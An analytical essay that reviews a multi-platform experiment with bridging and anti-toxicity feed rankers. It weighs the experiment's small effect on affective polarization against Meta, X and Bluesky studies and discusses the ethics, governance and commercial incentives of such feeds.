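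Most participants leaned Democratic, but the team estimates that polarization fell by 0.026 SD among Democrats and 0.032 SD among Republicans, which suggests that a more balanced sample would have given much the same result. However, the model behind this comparison seems to assume that, apart from the feeds' effects, both parties' answers would have changed in the same way between surveys. Its standard errors are too small for a model that lets the parties' answers change differently. The assumption is doubtful around an election, and it may also explain the odd result that news knowledge apparently fell by 0.15 SD among Republicans and rose slightly among Democrats. The later headlines may just have been harder for Republicans.

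The sample's political balance could matter more for engagement. Republicans' total active time fell by 0.69 minutes a day, while Democrats' hardly changed. The difference is statistically significant only at the 10% level, but it suggests that a sample with more Republicans might have shown a larger drop in active time.

The team argues that the estimate is too low because the rankers did not reach participants' phones. This is plausible for the participants, but it doesn't show that people who use only phones would react the same way.

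Finally, the effect is unclear among people who did not use X. When the team excluded everyone who had used X at all during the baseline weeks, polarization fell by only 0.015 SD, with a standard error of 0.016. Non-users supplied more than half of the survey answers, so the effect among X users must have been around −0.04 SD to produce the overall average. Most of the benefit may come from changing X, whose algorithm promotes hostile political posts, but the difference in effect between the two groups is probably not significant. The effect also returned to −0.027 SD when the team added back people who used X for up to five minutes a week, and changes to X's feed are unlikely to be the main cause with such light use.

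### Two and a half years of polarization

To give a sense of scale, the team compares the result with history. The thermometer gap between the parties in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the last four decades, so a reduction of 1.5 points corresponds to about two and a half years of growth:

1.48 points / 0.6 points per year ≈ 2.5 years

The arithmetic is right, and the comparison is useful because few people know how large 0.027 SD is. But the comparison is as uncertain as the 1.5 points, since the range for the thermometer gap corresponds to anything from no growth to about five years of it.

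The comparison also makes the effect sound larger than it is, because the yearly growth is slow. The 1.5-point effect is about 6% of the roughly 24 points of growth over forty years. A person whose gap shrinks from 40 points to 38.5 still strongly prefers their own party. The trial made the treated group slightly less polarized than a control group living through the same election, which is different from returning them to the polarization of two and a half years earlier. A one-time drop of this size would also leave the yearly growth unchanged.

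A review that the team cites found that one-off interventions, such as conversations and advertisements, reduce the gap by an average of 5.4 points, but that effect tends to wear off. A much smaller change could still matter because a platform could apply it to everyone and leave it running. That argument depends on the smaller effect lasting, which is why the missing January estimate matters.

### Unfinished analyses and a companion experiment

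The trial's results are still preliminary in some respects. Condom-Tibau and colleagues cited the paper as a preprint in September 2026. The trial's team has not yet released the data or its analyses of political and toxic content, and expects to write at least two more papers. It has 196 million posts and comments from participants' feeds. Analyzing them could show whether the rankers made feeds less hostile, and whether the people whose feeds changed most also changed their attitudes most.

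Three of the trial's researchers have also published a related experiment that used the same infrastructure. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit from some of 664 desktop users for six weeks. They expected this might help people's mental health, but symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points.

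Another group had a similar share of posts hidden at random, and their mental health did not change, so hiding posts alone can't explain the result. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD among people who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds. The harm was greater for people whose feeds had a larger share of posts from ordinary users rather than big accounts. The researchers suspect that the filter reduced people's contact with their own social circle, partly by hiding what their friends were angry about.

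The main trial found no similar effect. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranker also acted against hostile posts, but the change in well-being was +0.003 SD (standard error 0.027), so a decline of 0.15 SD is very unlikely. Participants answered different questions in the two experiments, about good spirits and rest in one and clinical symptoms in the other, and the companion experiment was much smaller. The difference between the treatments could also matter, since the ranker moved hostile posts down the feed, where people could still find them, while the filter hid them completely.

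## Why did this trial find an effect where Meta's experiments found none?

The best-known earlier experiments on feeds and polarization, which academics and Meta staff ran together on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, had no detectable effect on affective polarization. The most likely reason is that they changed which sources people saw, or in what order, and left most of the hostile political posts alone. The results also differ less than they seem to, because an effect of 0.027 SD is so close to zero that one team could reasonably call it a finding and another a null result.

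### What Meta changed

Three of the experiments altered the feed itself, each for about three months. One of them, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), moved some users to a newest-first feed. Time on Facebook fell by 21%, according to *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* (2023) by Dean Eckles, a former Facebook employee who had published his predictions before seeing the results. On Facebook, the new feed nearly halved uncivil content but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Affective polarization did not change significantly.

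Guess also led an experiment that removed every reshared post from people's Facebook feeds, reported in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023). People saw much less political news and clicked less. If anything, they became slightly more polarized (Eckles gives a 95% range of −0.005 to +0.030 SD for affective polarization).

The third experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), targeted echo chambers. It studied 23,377 users and, for the treated half, moved down everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. The share of posts from such sources fell from 54% to 36%. Less than half of the posts that replaced them came from sources with opposing politics, and the rest came from sources with no clear leaning. Treated users engaged with the like-minded posts they did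 see at a higher rate than the control group. The estimated effect on affective polarization was within 0.03 SD of zero and not significant.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports another experiment from the same project, in which removing political advertisements had no detectable effect on polarization. In a further experiment from the project, Matthew Gentzkow, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* reports that the effect on affective polarization was very close to zero. If six weeks without Facebook did so little, removing one kind of post from it was unlikely to do much. Adding better posts might still help, since people who leave the platform don't see those either.

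Meta could not block any of these papers. Michael Wagner, the academic who evaluated the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said that "Meta set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence. His criticism is more a reason to ask which feeds went untested than to doubt the results.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a later study conducted without X's involvement, also found no effect on affective polarization. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the newest-first feed, assigned at random. Some participants already used the newest-first feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

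Turning the algorithm on shifted people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. Turning it off did not shift them back. The researchers think this is because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. They suggest something similar could explain Meta's null results, since Meta's teams only turned their algorithm off.

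This explains the result for opinions well, but not for affective polarization, which barely moved when the algorithm was turned on (−0.004 SD) or off (+0.002 SD). Both estimates come from an index that combines affective polarization with party loyalty. Party loyalty rarely changes in seven weeks, so the index could have hidden a small effect. Still, Milli and colleagues had found only months earlier that Twitter's algorithm promoted hostile posts, so it is awkward for critics of engagement-based ranking that turning the algorithm off didn't make people warmer toward their opponents.

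### Where the thermometer did move

The clearest positive result comes from a method first tested on a fixed set of posts. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), Chenyan Jia and colleagues adapted social scientists' measures of antidemocratic attitudes to score posts. A language model's scores agreed with those of trained human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. When the researchers re-ranked the fixed feed by this score, participants' animosity toward the other party fell. But the researchers had chosen those posts, and people's own feeds might contain too few like them for re-ranking to matter.

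Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, took the score to people's own feeds on X. This is the ten-day experiment whose browser extension the trial adapted, and *Science* published it in 2025. The model checked each political post for eight attitudes:

- dislike of the other party and its supporters
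- approval of breaking democratic rules
- approval of violence for the party's sake
- willingness to back candidates who would break democratic rules
- rejection of cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to mix with the other party's supporters
- a slanted reading of facts that have become political

A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of these attitudes. One that calls the other party's voters traitors might express only one or two and keep its place in the feed. If it also says that nobody should befriend them, that compromise is betrayal and that officials should throw out their ballots, it would probably reach four. A third of the political posts in participants' feeds met this threshold.

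Participants used their feeds as usual for three days, and then the researchers changed the feeds for seven days. They ran two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, they pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91%, and warmth toward the other party rose by 2.1 points. In the other, with 529 people, they inserted about 11 hostile posts a day, which raised exposure by 23%, and warmth fell by 2.5 points. Oddly, the much smaller change in exposure had an effect of about the same size. Nyhan and colleagues had suggested that adding like-minded content might do more harm than removing it does good. The same may be true of hostile posts, but the uncertainty ranges are so wide that the pattern could easily be chance.

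The other positive result is from an experiment on Facebook in which Levy (2021) asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the opposing political side. Stray had cited this experiment when arguing for more varied feeds. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* gives the effect as 0.03 SD, or 0.96 points on the thermometer.

| What changed | Length of change | Effect on affective polarization (95% range) |
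|---|---|---|
| Newest-first feed, Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | No significant change |
| No reshares, Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | −0.005 to +0.030 SD |
| Fewer like-minded sources, Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | Within 0.03 SD of zero, not significant |
| Algorithm switched on, X, 2023 | 7 weeks | −0.004 SD (about −0.04 to +0.03), mixed index |
| Algorithm switched off, X, 2023 | 7 weeks | +0.002 SD (about −0.03 to +0.03), mixed index |
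| Hostile posts moved down, X, 2024 | 7 days | Other party 2.1 points warmer (0.2 to 4.1) |
| Hostile posts added, X, 2024 | 7 days | Other party 2.5 points colder (0.2 to 4.8) |
| Subscriptions to opposing news, Facebook (Levy) | About 2 months | Gap 0.96 points narrower, or 0.03 SD |
| The trial's five rankers, 2024–25 | 3 to 4 months | −0.027 SD (−0.051 to −0.003); gap 1.5 points narrower |

Stray's team describes its 1.5-point effect as similar to the 2.1 points Piccardi and colleagues found on X, but the two numbers measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues asked only about feelings toward the other party, while the trial measured the gap between feelings toward the two parties. About half of the reduction in that gap came from people cooling toward their own side, so the comparable figure for the trial is more like 0.7 points. One would expect a smaller effect, because the trial's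 participants averaged 8.5 minutes a day on all three platforms combined, whereas the participants on X averaged 44 minutes a day there and had agreed to use it only in a browser.

### Would Meta have noticed 0.03 SD?

Meta's experiments probably would have detected an effect as large as this trial's, at least among the people in them. Nyhan and colleagues report that the smallest change in affective polarization they could reliably detect in their sample was 0.019 SD. On the usual definition of that threshold, they had about a 98% chance of detecting an effect the size of the trial's. Eckles puts the standard errors on Meta's survey outcomes at 0.01 SD or more, which would lower the chance to 77% at best. Even then, Meta's teams would have been somewhat unlucky to miss an effect of that size three times.

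Nyhan and colleagues weighted the estimates in their abstract to represent Facebook's users as a whole, which made the estimates less precise. They confidently claim only to rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, which is over four times the effect this trial found. Their paper therefore doesn't prove that feeds can't affect polarization.

Unlike Stray's team, Nyhan and colleagues also adjusted their results for the number of outcomes they tested. With the same adjustment, Stray's trial would have reported a null result for polarization too.

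One comparison does suggest a real difference. The middle of the range for removing reshares is about +0.013 SD, and the trial's estimate is −0.027 SD:

difference = −0.027 − 0.013 = −0.04 SD, with a standard error of about 0.015

If the two changes had the same true effect, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time. This calculation is rough because the two teams didn't use identical questions, but removing reshares probably does not have the same effect as the trial's feeds.

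### Platform, season or content?

The experiments in the table rule out several explanations. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in a week, although Meta's researchers wondered whether three months was too short. The trial and the experiment on X both took place during a bitter presidential election, when Nyhan and colleagues thought people might be especially hard to influence, though the 2020 and 2024 campaigns differed in many ways. Meta's researchers also pointed out that their participants' friends were still using the ordinary algorithm, but this was true in the trial as well.

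The platform can't be the whole explanation either. Levy found an effect on Facebook, where Meta's experiments found none, and Piccardi and colleagues found one on X, where Gauthier and colleagues found none. The platform could still matter a great deal, because the share of political content in people's feeds was so different. It was about 7% for the median Facebook user in 2020 and 32% among the participants on X, although the researchers had screened out X users whose feeds had hardly any political content.

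The remaining possible explanation is what the researchers did to the content, and Stray's team favours it. In announcing the results, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge says that Meta "was testing different algorithms", including one that showed people more of the other side without looking for posts likely to bridge the divide. The number of posts removed also makes this explanation plausible. By moving down like-minded sources, Nyhan and colleagues removed about 1.2 uncivil posts a day from a person's feed, out of more than 250 posts. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 15 hostile posts a day, out of about 158. The two teams defined hostility differently, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

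This explanation is convincing only in its general form, that a feed has to change much of someone's political content to affect how they feel about opponents. Levy's experiment gives no more support than the trial does to the narrower claim that Meta's experiments found no effect because they lacked *bridging* content. Levy's participants subscribed to ordinary outlets from the opposing side, whose articles had not been chosen to appeal to both sides.

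These experiments also cannot separate the effect of the kind of content from the effect of the amount. Researchers could do that by removing the same number of posts from the feeds of two groups on the same platform, hostile political posts for one group and calm political posts for the other. If only the first group came to feel warmer toward its political opponents, the change would be due to the hostility of the removed posts rather than their number.

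### A test on Bluesky

Another recent experiment did target content, but it doesn't settle the question. William Brady and colleagues built three feeds on Bluesky and randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest posts first. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", held back toxic posts and posts from people who post constantly, and favoured constructive dialogue. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) reports that, compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed raised moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

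People on the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile toward the other party, but that belief about other users can change without anyone's own feelings changing. According to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the diversified feed did not significantly change animosity. But the researchers designed the study to detect effects of 0.20 SD, about seven times the size of the trial's effect, so it could easily have missed one that small. Bluesky's users also lean left and may not have been seeing many posts from the other side to begin with.

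After the election, people using the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people using the engagement feed did, so a calmer feed evidently doesn't have to be less pleasant. The trial's participants, by contrast, rated their experiences slightly worse.

### How much could be luck?

The trial's result on its own could be luck, but the experiment on X provides stronger evidence when its two main results are considered together. Each only just passes the 5% threshold (p = 0.035 and 0.036), but they come from separate groups of people and point in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. If hostile posts had no effect, the chance of results this strong would be about 0.3%, by a standard method of combining them. Short surveys inside the feed gave similar results.

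Stray's team writes that its own result, the one from the X experiment and Levy's together suggest "the beginning of a replicable paradigm". That may be right, but the team chose the other two as the most similar experiments after their results were known, and someone else could have chosen differently. Gauthier and colleagues also changed what people saw on X, and Nyhan and colleagues also showed people more content from the other side. There are reasonable grounds for leaving these studies out, but those grounds would be more convincing if someone had written them down before running another trial.

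### Small and lasting, or large and brief?

The 5.4-point average for mostly one-off interventions comes from a 2025 meta-analysis by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, who seriously doubted that such effects last or that anyone could deliver them to a whole country. Stray's team replies that a 1.5-point effect matters more if it reaches everyone and never wears off.

The arithmetic is on the team's side, if the effect really persists. Suppose a conversation narrows someone's gap by 5.4 points, and half of whatever remains disappears every two weeks. Adding up the benefit over time gives:

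5.4 × 2 / ln 2 ≈ 15.6 point-weeks

If a conversation's effect fades quickly, a feed that keeps the gap 1.5 points narrower passes the conversation's cumulative effect in a little over ten weeks. If the conversation's effect took three months to halve, the feed would need about 16 months. If the feed's true effect were only 0.3 points, which is within the trial's range, it would need a year to match even the conversation that fades quickly. Reach matters at least as much as duration. If one person in ten takes part in a conversation, the average effect across the population starts at 0.54 points and falls from there.

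The evidence for a "lasting" effect is weak, because the trial's pooled estimate can't show whether the effect was growing or shrinking. The experiment on X also gives some reason for caution. Moving hostile posts down made people about 5 points less angry in surveys shown in their feed, but the survey after the experiment found no significant change in how often they had felt angry over the week. People did still feel warmer toward the other party in that later survey, but it came only a day after their feeds had changed back.

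A feed's effect only has to last while people are using it, since a platform can keep running it, but the effect could fade if people get used to the feed. Testing for this would require surveying the same people about once a month for at least a year without changing the feed.

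## Is it right to design feeds that change how people feel about opponents?

Everyone in the trial had given informed consent to let researchers alter their feeds, although they didn't know which feed they would get. A platform that adopted one of the rankers would probably not ask its users for consent. Stray's team writes in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that designing such algorithms "naturally raises serious ethical and political questions", but discusses them only briefly. Critics had already been raising these questions for several years.

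### Is it manipulation?

People open a social media app to see what their friends are doing or to follow the news. If the company arranges the posts to make them like the other party more, they can't see which posts it moved or why. Disliking a party is also partly a judgement about what that party has done, and a company that changes the feeling by rearranging posts, without giving people a reason, bypasses that judgement.

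Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, makes a similar objection to an early version of Ovadya's proposal. Clyde compares a bridging feed with a citizens' assembly, in which a representative group of people spends several days discussing an issue with experts and a moderator. Members often end up less polarized, but Clyde values assemblies because members leave with opinions they can endorse on reflection. A bridging feed nudges people toward less polarized views without that reflection.

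Defenders of these feeds usually argue that every ranking shapes attitudes, so a company might as well choose a good influence over a bad one. Twitter's engagement-based feed left readers feeling worse about their opponents than a newest-first feed did, but a newest-first feed also has a bias, since it shows more from accounts that post more often.

The existing feed isn't a neutral default, but that doesn't answer the charge of manipulation. A doctor can't avoid influencing patients by the order in which she describes their options, but that doesn't entitle her to choose the order that gets the decision she wants. If steering people without their knowledge is wrong, pointing out that existing feeds also influence people mostly shows that engagement-based ranking may be wrong too.

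A better defence of these feeds depends on how they change people's feelings. Suppose a newspaper reports that a blue governor has taken a bribe. The report will make greens like blues less, so a feed trained to make people rate their opponents more warmly would learn to rank it low. A feed that favours well-argued posts over insults could still show it near the top. Both feeds might reduce hostility by the same amount, but the first would do it by keeping people from learning about things like the bribe.

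Stray suggested in 2021 that platforms might eventually put predicted effects on polarization into the ranking score. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* (2023), by Stray, Ravi Iyer and Helena Puig Larrauri, says that an imperfect measure of conflict can help "as long as it is not used strongly as a model objective". That limit is sensible, because a company can use the measure to check whether a feed is doing harm without building a system to improve the score by any available means.

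Disclosure would also help. Add News could easily label each story it inserts, so people would know what the company had done and could judge the story for themselves. The trial kept participants from knowing which feed they had, so it is still unknown whether the feeds would reduce polarization if people knew their purpose.

Withdrawing an influence is also easier to defend than adding one. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri describe how Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts, after which angry reactions to such posts fell by more than half. Facebook was still making a choice about politics, but it was choosing to stop rewarding posts for making people angry enough to reply.

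### What if the anger is justified?

Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, argue that polarization can result from a society becoming more democratic. When a group that has been denied equal rights demands them, people who benefit from the existing order often react with hostility. The gap between the two sides grows, and researchers who measure it with a feeling thermometer record it as a problem.

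Their main example is Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence and racism that organized largely on social media. Since it began, White Americans' racial attitudes have become more divided by party, mostly because White Democrats have become more favourable toward Black people. Kreiss and McGregor consider this kind of polarization good. They also point out that the less polarized period that many scholars seem nostalgic for overlapped with White authoritarian rule in the American South, which both parties generally tolerated.

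A feeling thermometer can't distinguish hostility toward a real threat from hostility based on a false belief. If a party proposes to take away a minority's right to vote, and members of that minority lower their rating of the party from 40 to 10, the gap between that rating and the rating of their own party grows by 30 points. It would grow by the same amount if they had lowered their rating because of a false rumour. A feed that brought the rating back up to 40 would look equally successful in both cases.

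Bridging could also weaken a movement's message. Clyde asks whether climate advocates should have to soften their warnings. Suppose 80% of greens and 15% of blues approve of a blunt, accurate warning, while 60% of greens and 40% of blues approve of a vaguer one. A system that scores posts by their lowest approval rate in either group gives the blunt warning 0.15 and the vague one 0.40. Advocates can still publish the blunt warning, but fewer people will see it, and advocates will learn to write vaguer ones.

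The reply comes from conflict transformation, a peacebuilding tradition that underlies Stray's earlier work and tries to change how people fight without stopping them from fighting. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri start from the psychologist Morton Deutsch's distinction between constructive and destructive conflict. Suppose greens and blues disagree about rent control. They may march, strike, campaign and try to vote each other out of office, all of which can be constructive. The conflict becomes destructive when it no longer depends on what started it, so that settling the rent dispute might not end it. Each side turns from persuasion to threats and deception, pressure to agree grows within each camp, and militants push aside anyone willing to compromise.

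The paper connects this to agonistic democracy, a theory developed by the political philosopher Chantal Mouffe. Mouffe thinks political groups often have goals that can't be reconciled, and that a democracy should acknowledge this. It should give people real alternatives to choose between, and institutions in which they treat each other "not as enemies to be destroyed, but as adversaries", who try to defeat each other but accept each other's right to fight back.

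Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri conclude that platforms should try to make constructive conflict more rewarding than destructive conflict, without judging which side is right. Every mass movement claims to be fighting for justice, and Stray and his coauthors don't think companies are equipped to decide which ones are, or should have the power to. They regard suppressing all conflict as authoritarian, but also think supporting every side without limit lets conflicts escalate.

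This answers the claim that anyone who wants less hostility must want less protest, but it doesn't fully answer Kreiss and McGregor, who object to treating unequal sides alike. Mouffe's theory supports them on one point. Adversaries have to recognize each other's right to take part, so a party that wants to exclude a minority from politics has broken the rule that would entitle it to respect. Applying that rule means deciding who has broken it, and Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri want to keep that judgement away from platforms. Nobody in this exchange has shown how a platform could apply the rule without making that judgement.

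The trial can't show whether its feeds transformed conflict or only calmed it. Stray's team says it wanted to make conflict constructive, but none of its primary outcomes measured whether people were still as willing to protest, campaign or argue for the policies they support. A movement that needs its supporters' loyalty would also want to know whether the apparent drop in people's warmth toward their own party was real.

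### Who pays for the agreement?

Two hostile parties can agree in disliking a third group. Suppose a town has 50 greens and 50 blues, and five people in each party belong to a religious minority. A post blaming the minority for crime gets 30 approvals from each party. Its approval rate is 0.60 on both sides, the same as the photographs of the neighbour's garden, so a bridging system would rank the two posts equally. If the system treated the minority as a third group, and none of its members approved, the post's lowest approval rate in any group would be zero.

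Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge this danger and suggest that a platform may need extra rules about which kinds of bridging to promote. Rules against attacks on protected groups would catch the crudest posts, but would be less useful against a polite argument that both parties should stop spending money on the minority's schools. Counting the minority as one of the groups to be bridged would help, but someone would have to decide which groups count, and any group on the list would get something close to a veto.

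The Challenging Stereotypes ranker came close to this problem when it counted a Democratic politician's rejection of reparations for African Americans as usefully surprising. People can oppose reparations without prejudice, and plenty of Democrats do. But the post would unite Democrats and Republicans in refusing something many Black Americans are asking for. A designer thinking only about the two parties could easily miss that.

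Rewarding a civil tone raises a related problem because the people with the most reason to be angry may find it hardest to sound calm. "Toxicity" has no agreed definition, an objection by the researcher Nate Matias that Farrell (2024) discusses in *Platforms, Polarization and Democracy*. Matias also thinks the word lets people avoid harder arguments about what is wrong with a post.

Toxicity classifiers can be heavily biased against some dialects. The University of Washington's Allen School of computer science (2019) reported that in one dataset the software wrongly labelled 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in general American English. In another dataset, the figures were 26% and 5%.

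Those errors concern dialect, but the subject of a post matters too. *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* examined real posts from a neighbourhood-based platform. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism, and so did human users. A platform therefore can't solve the problem just by replacing classifiers with human reactions, since a score based on approval from both parties could reproduce the same bias.

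Jigsaw's newer classifiers might help, because they give higher scores to personal stories, such as an account of being followed around a shop. In the trial's "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" formula, a score of 0.9 for personal story adds 0.15 to a post's total. But if the four toxicity classifiers each score the post 0.4 too high, it loses 0.20, which is more than it gained. A high score for reasoning or compassion could make up the difference.

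Moving a post down is milder than deleting it. The evidence above is also about toxicity classifiers, so it doesn't show that the bridging classifiers are biased in the same way. A platform should test for this bias before launching such a feed, which it could do fairly easily by scoring posts that describe the same events in different dialects, or that describe racism and other kinds of mistreatment in equally angry words.

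### Would less hostility help democracy?

Much of the concern about affective polarization rests on the belief that it damages democracy. *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* describes sharp disagreement among scholars about this. Stray's team acknowledges in a footnote that some researchers find limited evidence that affective polarization is linked to support for undemocratic norms or political violence.

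The most direct challenge comes from Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* They ran five experiments in which they changed people's feelings about the other party and then looked for political consequences. In four of them, participants played three rounds of a game with what they believed was a member of the other party. The partner could send the participant part of a sum of money. The researchers tripled whatever the partner sent, and the participant could return a share. They randomly assigned participants to partners who sent either a large amount or nothing.

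Meeting trusting partners made people much warmer toward the other party and more comfortable with the idea of dealing with its members. But it didn't change their support for democratic norms. They were no more likely to hold their own representatives in Congress to account for votes they disagreed with, and no more supportive of bipartisanship. The fifth experiment tested whether the earlier results were specific to the game by correcting people's misperceptions of the other party and asking them to think about a friend who belonged to it.

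The experiments had 12,341 participants. Broockman and colleagues describe the change in feelings as equivalent to undoing three decades of polarization, which would be about 18 points at the rate of 0.6 points a year that Stray's team uses. That is 12 times the effect of the trial's feeds. If a change that large didn't strengthen support for democratic norms, a change of 1.5 points is unlikely to do so quickly. But Broockman and colleagues measured only immediate consequences, and a feed might act over years.

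A newer experiment in nine democracies suggests the opposite. According to the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* (2026), the researchers told a third of participants that people on opposite sides often have a lot in common, and asked them to name at least three similarities. These participants' polarization scores fell by 3 to 10 points. They also became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of compromise and democratic principles.

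Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, concludes that polarization causes intolerance and weakens support for democratic norms. He may be right, but thinking about what you share with opponents could make you more willing to compromise even if you didn't like them any better. The exercise also had no effect in the United States, where the trial took place. Berntzen suggests that American studies have found no consequences because such methods don't reduce polarization there. That can't explain Broockman and colleagues' results, because their game did make Americans warmer toward the other party.

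Warmth toward opponents and support for violence can also change independently. Voelkel and colleagues (2024) tested 25 short treatments on about 32,000 Americans. Animosity fell most when treatments showed people sympathetic individuals from the other side or stressed identities that both sides share. Correcting false beliefs about opponents' views did more to reduce support for undemocratic practices. Ovadya and Thorburn cite an early report of this project, in which one intervention reduced animosity but increased support for violence. A single such result among so many treatments could be chance, but it is a good reason to measure support for violence separately, as Stray's trial did.

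Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri argue that reducing affective polarization is a reasonable place to start, because hostility grows long before violence does and many conflict researchers treat it as a warning sign. However, a warning sign may not be a cause, and if hostility doesn't cause violence, reducing it won't prevent violence. A simpler defence is that it is bad for people to despise their neighbours, whether or not it harms democracy. This seems true, but it justifies a more modest project. A platform could fairly claim to be making public life less unpleasant, but the present American evidence doesn't support a claim to be saving democracy.

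### Who should decide?

Platform owners currently decide whether feeds should change how people feel about opponents, since they control the ranking and can change it overnight. They know how their systems work and can run the experiments. But nobody elected them, and an owner who can make people like their opponents more can use much the same tools to make them like one party less. Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri want society rather than companies to decide what counts as constructive conflict, and they propose public measures agreed with people outside the platforms. They also argue, on practical grounds, that a company has little incentive to act if it expects criticism whatever it does.

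Letting users choose their own feeds is the most direct answer to the charge of manipulation, because a person who selects a feed labelled "less hostility between parties" has asked for the influence. But very few people use the controls that platforms already offer, and those who chose this feed would probably already be among the least hostile. Choice also works badly when one person's feed affects other people, since someone who enjoys being furious may be happy with a feed that leads him to shout at them. Choice can also exclude posts from the other side, as it did in Milli and colleagues' simulation.

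Ovadya proposes an alternative he calls platform democracy. A platform, or some outside body, would choose a representative sample of the people affected by a decision, much as courts choose juries. The members would hear from experts, deliberate with facilitators and recommend a policy. Ireland has used assemblies like this on abortion, and France on climate policy. Tools such as Polis could collect opinions from many more people than could attend. The members might decide, for example, whether a feed should reward bridging at all, and which groups' approval it should count.

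This would meet part of Clyde's objection, because people would have thought about the policy before a company applied it. On a platform with billions of users, though, nearly everyone would still be left out of the discussion. A sample of 150 people would include about 15 from a minority that makes up a tenth of the population, so the other members could easily outvote them on the questions that matter most to that minority. The convener also chooses the question and the experts, and a company could ignore a recommendation that cost it money.

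The best arrangement is probably for an assembly to recommend the default feed within limits that protect minorities' rights, for the company to publish the ranking rule and the results, and for anyone to be able to switch to another feed. Most people would keep the default, so the option to switch would amount to fairly weak consent, though more than users have given to engagement-based ranking.

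### What does a platform owe people whose feeds get worse?

Participants with the new feeds rated their experiences on the platforms slightly lower. Societies often ask people to accept small burdens for other people's benefit, as when a town limits noise at night, so a slightly worse feed isn't automatically unfair. But the people who make such rules normally have to show that the benefit is real and that a smaller burden wouldn't achieve it.

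The trial suggests that platforms may be able to reduce polarization without making users' experiences worse, since Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic roughly matched Add News on polarization and didn't significantly worsen people's experiences. If another trial confirmed this, a platform would have a hard time justifying Add News as a way to reduce polarization. It might still justify Add News as a way to inform people, though the trial found no gain in knowledge. The Bluesky experiment that Northwestern University describes also suggests that users can have a calmer feed without a worse experience.

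A platform would also need to know whose experience got worse. The average fall in the trial was 0.038 SD. That could mean everyone's experience became very slightly worse, or that one person in 26 had an experience a full standard deviation worse while nobody else noticed a difference. The second would be much harder to defend, particularly if the people affected were those who used the platform to organize or to talk about discrimination. Stray's team recommends monitoring for unintended harm, which should include looking for people like these as well as tracking the average.

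## Would platforms adopt such feeds, and what might change if they did?

A company that sells advertising would first ask how much attention a new feed would lose. Suppose one company owned Facebook, X and Reddit and earned $100 billion a year from advertising, in proportion to the time people spent on them. The trial's range for the change in total time is from a loss of nearly 5% to a gain of 0.3%, so the company could lose nearly $5 billion a year or gain up to $300 million. An executive probably wouldn't consider that effect small, even though researchers reasonably can.

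The real cost could be lower, because revenue doesn't depend only on time spent. Advertisers might pay more to appear beside calmer posts, and users might come back more often. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos reduced watch time at first but had increased it three months later. Still, a company would have to accept the early loss without knowing whether it would recover.

The increase in use on X is the best commercial argument for these feeds. If a calmer feed gets people to use X more, the company could earn more while reducing polarization. It is a little suspicious, though, that X hadn't already found such a gain, since platforms run A/B tests constantly and a ranking team would welcome even a 1% increase in the time people spend. Either X had never tested anything like these rankers, which is quite possible, or the gain doesn't extend to people on phones, which X could check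 in a few weeks.

### Why a company might still refuse

The trial changed Facebook, X and Reddit together, so it can't show what would happen to a company that acted alone. Participants who found their new Facebook feed dull couldn't switch to the usual version of X on the same computer. If Facebook alone changed its feed, they could, and Facebook might lose more of its users' time than it did in the trial. Each company might therefore accept a calmer feed if its competitors adopted one too, but refuse to go first.

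Platforms also face a political risk. If a classifier gives one party's politicians lower scores, either because they write more angrily or because the classifier is biased, that party will call the ranking censorship, and it may run the government that regulates the company. A company that ranks by engagement can at least say that its users chose what they clicked on.

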